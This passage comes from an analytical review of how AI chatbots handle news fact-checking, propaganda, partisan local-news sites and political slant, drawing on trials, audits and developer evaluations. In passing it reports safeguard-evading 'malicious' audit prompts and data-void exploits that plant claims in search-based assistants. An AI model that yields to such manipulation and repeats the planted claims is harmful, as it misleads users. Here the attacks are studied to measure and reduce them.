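People followed the chatbots' verdicts, right or wrong. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in the headline about as much as correctly calling it true raised it, so a chatbot would have to be right more often than wrong to do any good. Both chatbots easily met that standard. The left-leaning one judged about 88 to 91 percent of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one about 80 to 91 percent, depending on the trial and on whether the headlines were true.

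A verdict of "unverifiable" had no consistent effect on trust in true headlines. In the first trial, people trusted these headlines considerably less after that verdict, as if the chatbot had found evidence against them. An assistant that abstains should therefore say whether it found conflicting evidence or no evidence, since users may take a lack of evidence as a sign that the claim is false.

The chatbots' politics made little difference to how much users trusted headlines. In the first trial, a mismatch with the user's politics mattered only for true headlines that were also far from the user's views. Trust in those headlines rose less when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them than when a more moderate one did. Given a choice, 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives picked the chatbot on their own side, and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one.

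In the second trial, even after correct verdicts, conservatives trusted true headlines slightly less than liberals did. This included headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, which the two groups had trusted about equally at the start. He and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which the chatbots had to cite when they could. If so, citing an accurate source can make an accurate answer less convincing to one side, and a developer who replaced that source to please those users might make the answers less accurate.

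These trials probably show AI fact-checks at their best. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, so the chatbots could often find a published verdict. They would presumably make more mistakes on claims that nobody had checked, and people would follow those mistakes too. The researchers also measured trust right after the conversation, so the changes may have faded. And because every participant rated each headline before and after talking to a chatbot, some may have changed their ratings partly because they thought they were expected to.

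### Asking Grok and Perplexity

Users of the social network X can ask an AI chatbot to check a post by tagging the chatbot's account in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied such requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search company's chatbot. The latest version of their paper includes 1,555,275 requests in English. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rated Republicans' posts inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people had reached similar results in earlier research, so the difference in ratings alone doesn't show that the chatbots were biased.

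People who request fact-checks seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. Perplexity's model, checking a sample independently, agreed with about 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Community Notes can't help people with the accurate posts, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, and only 3.3 percent of the posts in the sample had a visible note. *Asking Grok* (2026), which examined 169,137 exchanges, found that Grok and Community Notes operate separately.

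Grok's answers gave users little help in judging how sure it was. It declined to judge only 2.1 percent of the posts it responded to, though it gave a mixed verdict on another 20 percent. Only 30.4 percent of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence.

Wack and Warren report that in the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). When experts disagree on about two posts in five, a flat "true" or "false" from either an assistant or a fact-checker often conveys more certainty than the evidence allows.

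Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers revealed which chatbot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Users evidently judge the assistant as a source too, and they can trust it more or less than its accuracy warrants because of the political side they associate it with.

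## Audits of public assistants on misleading and disputed news

In an audit, researchers ask public assistants such as Grok and Perplexity prepared questions, rather than questions chosen by users, and score the answers against facts they have already established. Because an audit tests the model, its search engine and the company's filters together, it comes closer to a user's experience than a controlled experiment does, but it rarely shows which part caused a mistake.

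### State propaganda in chatbots and search results

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested assistants on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers asked two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all rejected that premise.

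NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate yes or no (or directly challenged the false premise), accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did all three counted as "debunks", those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". The six chatbots answered 30 questions each and debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or complete failures.

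Some of those 45 contained useful information. For example, when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never reported it; the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did mention that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

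To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions and Google for all but three, so the summaries were not tested on the same questions.

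Both rules are lenient. A search page could pass with a single background article that never mentioned the claim, no matter how many false links appeared above it, and a chatbot could avoid complete failure with one caveat near the end. Neither rule measures what a hurried reader would believe.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is a fair criticism of the broader count, which includes muddled answers, but not of the comparison with search engines. The second is probably right, in which case the result doesn't measure the share of all answers that are wrong. It doesn't excuse the failures, since users most need help with obscure questions. Google also said it had updated some of the responses, and Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for the failed questions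 that NPR had shared. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore overstate any general improvement.

The AI answers linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as the search results did, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they treated those sites rather than from avoiding them. For example, when the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

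Other assistants accepted the same story. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik as evidence that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that the French government had identified as connected. In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its unsuccessful answers than in its successful ones. Relying on those sites may have caused the failures, or the harder questions may have had fewer good pages to cite.

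### Fewer refusals and more false answers

A year earlier, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 percent of their responses in August 2025, up from 18 percent in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard classifies every response as false, declined or debunked, so the other figures in the table can be calculated from these four.

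| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False or declined | 49% | 35% |
| False, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots both spread and corrected more falsehoods in 2025. Whether they did better overall depends on how one judges refusals to answer. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) counts refusals along with false answers in its "fail rate", which fell from 49 to 35 percent.

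Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* attributes the shift to two changes. Companies had updated their chatbots to answer more questions, and had given them access to the web. If the chatbots had answered every question in 2024 and made mistakes at the same rate as on the questions they did answer, 26 percent of their responses would have been false. By this rough estimate, about 8 of the 17 additional points could have come from answering more questions. The other 9 may have come from bad sources found through web search, or the questions that chatbots used to decline may have been harder than the rest.

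A third possibility is that the false claims were harder to detect in August 2025. NewsGuard picks claims that are spreading at the time, so the questions change each month. For June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers, 38 refusals and 198 debunks among 330 responses. The false share was 28 percent in June, 20 percent in July and 35 percent in August. The 15-point rise from July to August is nearly as large as the rise over the full year, yet refusals fell by only 5 points between those two months. The assistants did become less cautious, but comparing one August with another is not enough to measure precisely how much this increased false answers.

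The scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) gives false-answer rates of 56.67 percent for Inflection's Pi, 46.67 for Perplexity, 16.67 for Gemini and 10 for Claude. Each chatbot answered three questions about each of ten claims, so these rates correspond to 17, 14, 5 and 3 false answers out of 30. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Pi and Claude, but it could easily explain the gap between Gemini and Claude.

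A third of NewsGuard's questions were also malicious, meaning they were worded to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NPR asked no such questions, so the difference between its result of about a quarter and NewsGuard's 35 percent doesn't show that chatbots improved in 2026. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, a category that NewsGuard's monitor doesn't have.

Counting refusals as failures rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues found with ordinary tests. But counting only false answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused every question. Auditors need to publish the number of refusals as well as the number of false answers, and to distinguish refusals caused by too little evidence from those caused by policy.

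NewsGuard's audit, reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Users can't judge the state of the evidence from such a refusal, since a chatbot may decline even when evidence is plentiful.

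### Partisan sites posing as local news

State propaganda has few defenders in American politics, so these audits are weak evidence about fairness between parties. NewsGuard's election audit of September 2026 is more relevant because it concerned "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that present themselves as independent local newspapers. Its analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from Politico.

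The chatbots cited at least one of these partisan sites in 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 percent). In 7.7 percent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source cited in the text itself. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent. Only one answer told the user that a cited site was partisan.

These figures come from questions that the analysts built around the sites' own articles, so the rate for ordinary election questions must be lower. The audit also didn't measure whether the answers were false. A site funded by a party's allies may report a candidate's voting record correctly but leave out anything embarrassing. The clearest failure is the missing disclosure, because a reader who sees what looks like a local newspaper has no reason to suspect an omission.

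Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard has a financial stake in the problem. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, though anyone can easily check the citation count by asking the same questions.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that the left-leaning sites' much more frequent posting may explain this better than any political bias in the assistants. If so, the assistants' sources leaned left even though the assistants gave neither side extra weight, because an assistant that treats all pages alike will favour whichever side publishes more. Researchers would have to compare how often assistants cite left-leaning and right-leaning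 sites that published equally often on the same race to separate the two explanations.

A rule against undisclosed party funding would apply equally to both sides, but here it would remove about three times as many citations from the left as from the right. Anyone who judged the rule only by its results might call it biased.

Ratings of known outlets would be slow to include such sites. The Alaska Independent, which promotes one side in a close Senate race, registered its web address on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit came out. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated newspaper with a similar name, reported who was behind the site and traced a rival site, The Alaska Navigator, to a Republican-aligned group.

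*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes another network, which NPR found shortly before the election. Its ten supposed local news sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and cited the Beacon. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, cited the network. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

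Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. An assistant searching the same web therefore doesn't have to cite them. But Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7 percent of its answers in NewsGuard's audit. A site with 16 articles about one person may be easier to screen out than one that publishes every day.

### Ordinary news and its sources

Most of the questions so far were about known falsehoods, but those in the Stanford audit described earlier were about facts that the BBC had reported the same day. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports overall accuracy of 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0 for Grok 4, 93.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 85.0 for GPT-5 and 69.0 for the older GPT-4o mini.

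Each question offered five possible answers, which made the task easier. When the researchers asked the same questions with and without these options on one later day, accuracy averaged 16 to 17 percentage points lower without them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions as well as answering them, so the researchers warn against relying on its narrow lead. The test also favoured the chatbots because the BBC is easy to find on the web.

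Turning off web search cut accuracy from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent, so for news that is a few hours old, the choice of sources matters much more than what the model learned in training. Chatbots from different companies cited noticeably different sets of sites for the same event. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services in the test were in other languages. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which Stanford HAI says may have increased the preference for English.

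The European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC instead had journalists judge complete answers. For the October 2025 study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 organisations assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31 percent, and major inaccuracies affected 20 percent. An answer could therefore fail even if all its facts were right. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their work, but the missing attributions they found are still a real problem.

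Forum AI applied a still broader standard when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. At least 54 percent must therefore have failed on bias or sources alone. Those judgments depend heavily on the grader, who can fail an answer for not quoting another newspaper even if it contains no mistakes. The factual error rate is a better measure of whether the chatbots misinformed people, although it also includes long answers with one minor error.

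An assistant can cite good sources and still make claims they don't support. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the sources listed in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine individual claims. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the rest had no citation. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages.

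Web search can also miss good evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* reports that search produced only moderate gains in its tests, even though fact-checks of the claims were on the web. This is the strongest evidence that a shortage of reliable pages doesn't explain every failure.

### Data voids and deliberate targeting

Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are rare, according to NPR. Wack and other researchers have also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data.

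*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. It collected 2,268 responses, nine per model for each fabrication. The models rejected the fabrication in 81 percent of cases and repeated it in 3 percent. The remaining 16 percent would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. Models rejected 93 percent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76 percent of the others.

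Those averages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 30 percent of the stories. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already attracted attention, and newspapers write about those too, so some of the 17-point difference may be due to other coverage. But the models also repeated the particular vocabulary of corrections published before their training data ended. That makes it more likely that the fact-checks themselves had an effect, although the paper calls this part of its analysis exploratory.

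Another explanation for false answers is "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with their claims so that models will learn them or find them by searching. The best-known evidence is NewsGuard's March 2025 report on the Pravda network, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33 percent of the time. As evidence of intent, it quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

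In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this explanation by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland in April 2025. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in each country, which produced 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 answers (5 percent) and cited Pravda sites in 34 (8 percent). Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

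The researchers reasoned that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics, whereas data voids should produce them only where little other material exists. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 20 answered the researchers' own narrow questions and 14 answered NewsGuard's, which were also very specific. Each set of five questions received 160 answers, so the rates were 12.5 and 8.75 percent. None of the 96 answers about the widely debunked claims linked to Pravda.

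The pattern supports the role of data voids, but it doesn't rule out deliberate flooding. A network that published on every topic would also succeed mainly where nobody contradicted it. If Pravda hadn't published its stories, a search on those narrow topics might have found nothing, leaving the chatbot no false story to cite.

This audit also could not show whether propaganda had influenced the models in training, because the chatbots it tested could search the web. Most of the models in use that April had probably seen little of the network's output during training, since DFRLab found very few Pravda articles in Common Crawl as late as November 2024. The studies of Chinese state media are much better evidence that a government can influence a model through its training data, whether or not it means to.

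The evidence about intent is mixed. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning by the American Sunlight Project that the Pravda network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics, but Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. They add that Russian operatives often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which makes Dougan's boast weak evidence of success. NewsGuard's co-chief executive had earlier blamed a scarcity of reliable information in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Whatever Pravda's intent, others could exploit data voids deliberately. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) shows that attackers can get their claims into assistants' answers by creating pages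 on topics with little reliable coverage.

The gap between NewsGuard's 33 percent and Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent has more to do with method. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to evade safeguards, published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring scheme, and included in its figure some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own two-category scoring was lenient, because an answer that presented a Pravda story as one of several "conflicting reports" did not count as supporting it. About a third of the answers with Pravda links presented stories this way, which is a failure of source weighting because it gives a propaganda site the same standing as a newspaper.

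A leading question can also turn an ordinary topic into a data void by making the search match propaganda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The audit measured how often the chatbots cited Russian state media when asked about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About one in five queries returned such citations, and the share rose as the questions became more biased, according to FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). A user who already half believes a story is therefore more likely to be given its sources as evidence. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, though, since only a small number of the Pravda links supported falsehoods.

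The two explanations call for different remedies. Blocking known propaganda sites would stop their flood of content, but other sites could still fill the data void. Publishing a reliable account or a fact-check would help fill it. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query falls into a data void. The assistant could then tell the user that it had found the story only on one group of related sites, which is more useful than refusing to answer or listing conflicting reports.

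### Why the failure rates differ

The audits report failure rates from 5 to 90 percent. The table gives each audit's main result and, where known, the number of answers.

| Audit | Sample | Questions | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 on Kremlin claims, most of them narrow | Supported the false claim | 5% |
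| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 chatbots, about 300 answers | Neutral, leading and malicious, on current falsehoods | Repeated the false claim | 35% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | 4 chatbots, over 3,000 answers | General news | Any significant problem, including sourcing | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 6 chatbots, 12,600 answers | Multiple choice, on that day's BBC reports | Chose a wrong option | 12% |
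| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 chatbots | Elections | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | Neutral and leading, on state-backed falsehoods | Muddled or completely wrong | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | 10 Western chatbots | 10 pro-China falsehoods | Did not debunk the claim | 24% |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | 7 chatbots, 168 answers | Topics that partisan sites had covered | Cited a partisan site posing as local news | 48% |
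| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 4 models, 2,268 answers | 63 fabrications from influence operations | Did not clearly reject the fabrication | 19% |

The failure rate can change severalfold depending on what counts as a failure. In the last row, it would be 3 percent instead of 19 if only repeating the fabrication counted. Forum AI's 90 percent would fall to 36 if only factual errors counted. NewsGuard's rate for August 2024 was 18 percent, or 49 percent if refusals count as failures.

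The choice of questions matters about as much. NewsGuard looks for falsehoods that are spreading now, often before anyone has published a correction. The Stanford researchers asked about facts that a major broadcaster had just put online. Accuracy fell sharply when they added a false detail to a question. A small change in wording can therefore matter more than the difference between the best and worst leading chatbots.

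A large number of answers can also make an audit look more precise than it is. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers came from 13 questions, and NewsGuard's roughly 300 came from ten claims. Asking more chatbots about the same claim shows how they differ but gives little evidence of how they would handle other claims. One unusually convincing forgery among ten claims can raise every chatbot's failure rate by up to 10 percentage points.

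None of these rates estimates how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use. That would require a random sample of users' actual questions, which the companies that hold those records have not given auditors. Alyukov and colleagues ask the companies to release at least aggregated data, which would show how often users' questions fall into data voids and how often they contain a false premise.

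## Tests of political slant and attempts to change it

An assistant shows political slant when it systematically favours one side. It can do this even if it gets every fact right, because it also chooses what to mention and sometimes offers an opinion. The slant can come from giving some sources more or less weight than their accuracy warrants, from values the model picked up in post-training, or from a developer's instructions. Researchers measure slant with political quizzes, user ratings, and matched requests from opposing sides, all of which are better at detecting it than at explaining its cause.

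### Political quizzes

Outside researchers most often use quizzes written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 questions on economic and social views, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and recorded the most common answer. If a chatbot declined to choose, they told it to pick an option, up to five times.

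Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered leaned left. Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, scored furthest right on both quizzes, but its answers to 42.5 percent of the questions changed between attempts, so its exact position is unreliable.

The quizzes mostly ask about values, which a newspaper's accuracy can't settle, and they don't give the chatbot any documents to weigh. But the result for Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, does bear on sources. Truth Search runs on Perplexity's technology and cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, in articles that often had little to do with the question. Its answers were still left of centre on both quizzes, so its citations alone would have given a misleading picture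 of their slant. Restricting an assistant's sources evidently doesn't change its slant if the model barely uses them.

Questionnaire results may not carry over to practical decisions either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians had also answered, and all 66 came out to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda after reading the government's short summary of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of them. The other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referenda.

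Eight models are a small sample, and the change from a four-point scale to yes or no accounts for some of the difference. The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referenda, most of which predate the current models' training. Grok 4.20 answered no 45 times, rejecting proposals from the left and the right at almost the same rate. On a test with mostly progressive proposals, this pattern would look like conservatism.

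A quiz score is also a doubtful guide to how a model judges news. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), cited by Barmettler, found that 96.3 percent of the models it tested fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Yet the models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, when models that used their own quiz positions as the centre would be expected to label them right-leaning. They also correctly identified only 19.2 percent of far-left material and 2.0 percent of far-right material.

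### Ratings by users of both parties

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those from seven.

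The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence, since Democrats have little reason to imagine a slant towards their own side. On average, raters saw a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they could not distinguish from neutral. They rated models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, as the second most slanted, after OpenAI's.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Users found the resulting answers less slanted and better, and were more willing to use the model. In a later round, described in Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant highest in quality. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce slant, whatever governments require.

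But the neutral answers used "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration" noticeably more often. An assistant could lower its perceived slant by changing its wording in this way while relying on the same sources. Raters see only the finished answer, so they can't easily tell when the assistant has ignored an accurate report. For example, a calm, balanced profile of a candidate could leave out a scandal and still look neutral to anyone who hadn't heard of it.

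The questions were also about matters such as the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. Hall told Harrison that what users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that the group planned to test questions with clear answers. A plainly factual tone might itself strike people as biased, in which case training on users' ratings could teach an assistant to hedge accurate statements that one party dislikes.

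### Matched requests from opposite sides

AI developers have built tests that compare how a model treats opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model would score badly if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Two other scores measure how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

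Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its replies, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok and 31 percent for Llama. Llama had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent.

The comparison wasn't entirely equal because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic reports that such instructions can make a considerable difference, so GPT-5's score may not reflect what ChatGPT users would have seen.

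Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. It didn't obviously favour itself, since two competitors scored higher. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. But models tend to share errors, so this agreement is weak evidence that the grades are accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. They disagreed most about Llama, so its very low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

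The even-handedness score has a more basic limitation as a test of how models weigh sources. A model scores higher for giving similar evidence for both sides, which is reasonable if the user wants two persuasive essays. But in some prompts the user asks what research supports a position, and the research may favour one side. A model that reported this accurately could lose points. A model could also get full marks while drawing both replies from the same party's newspapers, as long as the replies were equally thorough.

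OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach with about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- repeating and intensifying the user's political language
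- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says that the two GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. The models showed little bias on neutral questions but more on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Averaging the results for charged liberal and conservative questions would hide that difference.

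OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. For example, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal 1 percent of political responses if one response in 100 were political, or 10 percent if one in 1,000 were.

More importantly, OpenAI left web search out of the test because search relies on separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The score therefore doesn't measure whether ChatGPT skips accurate conservative or liberal newspapers when it searches the web.

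Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade their own products, because a slanted model may miss its own slant and the public won't trust the result. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Grok, for example, scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, yet in the late summer of 2025 American raters judged it the furthest left of the major models. These results are compatible, because a model can argue well for either side on request and still give a left-wing answer to a neutral question. Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations for a lack of transparency. The criticism applies better to OpenAI, since Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

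### Newer scores and the rules behind them

Anthropic has kept running its test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 percent for Mythos 5 to 2.1 percent for Mythos 5.1. In May, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives.

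The improvement in Mythos 5.1 came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position, which have little to do with judging news. The same document reports that when Mythos 5.1 had to answer factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can therefore become more even-handed without becoming more careful about facts. Scores are also so close to 100 percent that the test has little room to distinguish future models.

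Anthropic's November 2025 rules tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. They require factual accuracy on every topic but call for multiple perspectives only where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) restates the aim as "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and its test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist".

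Both companies thus distinguish settled matters from open ones. Applying that distinction requires information about whether a consensus exists, which a model can get only from sources. If its training text or search results overrepresent one side, it may treat an open question as settled, or a settled one as open, while following the rule as written. The mistake might not show up in either company's score, because a grading model trained on similar text could make it too.

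### Answers during the 2026 elections

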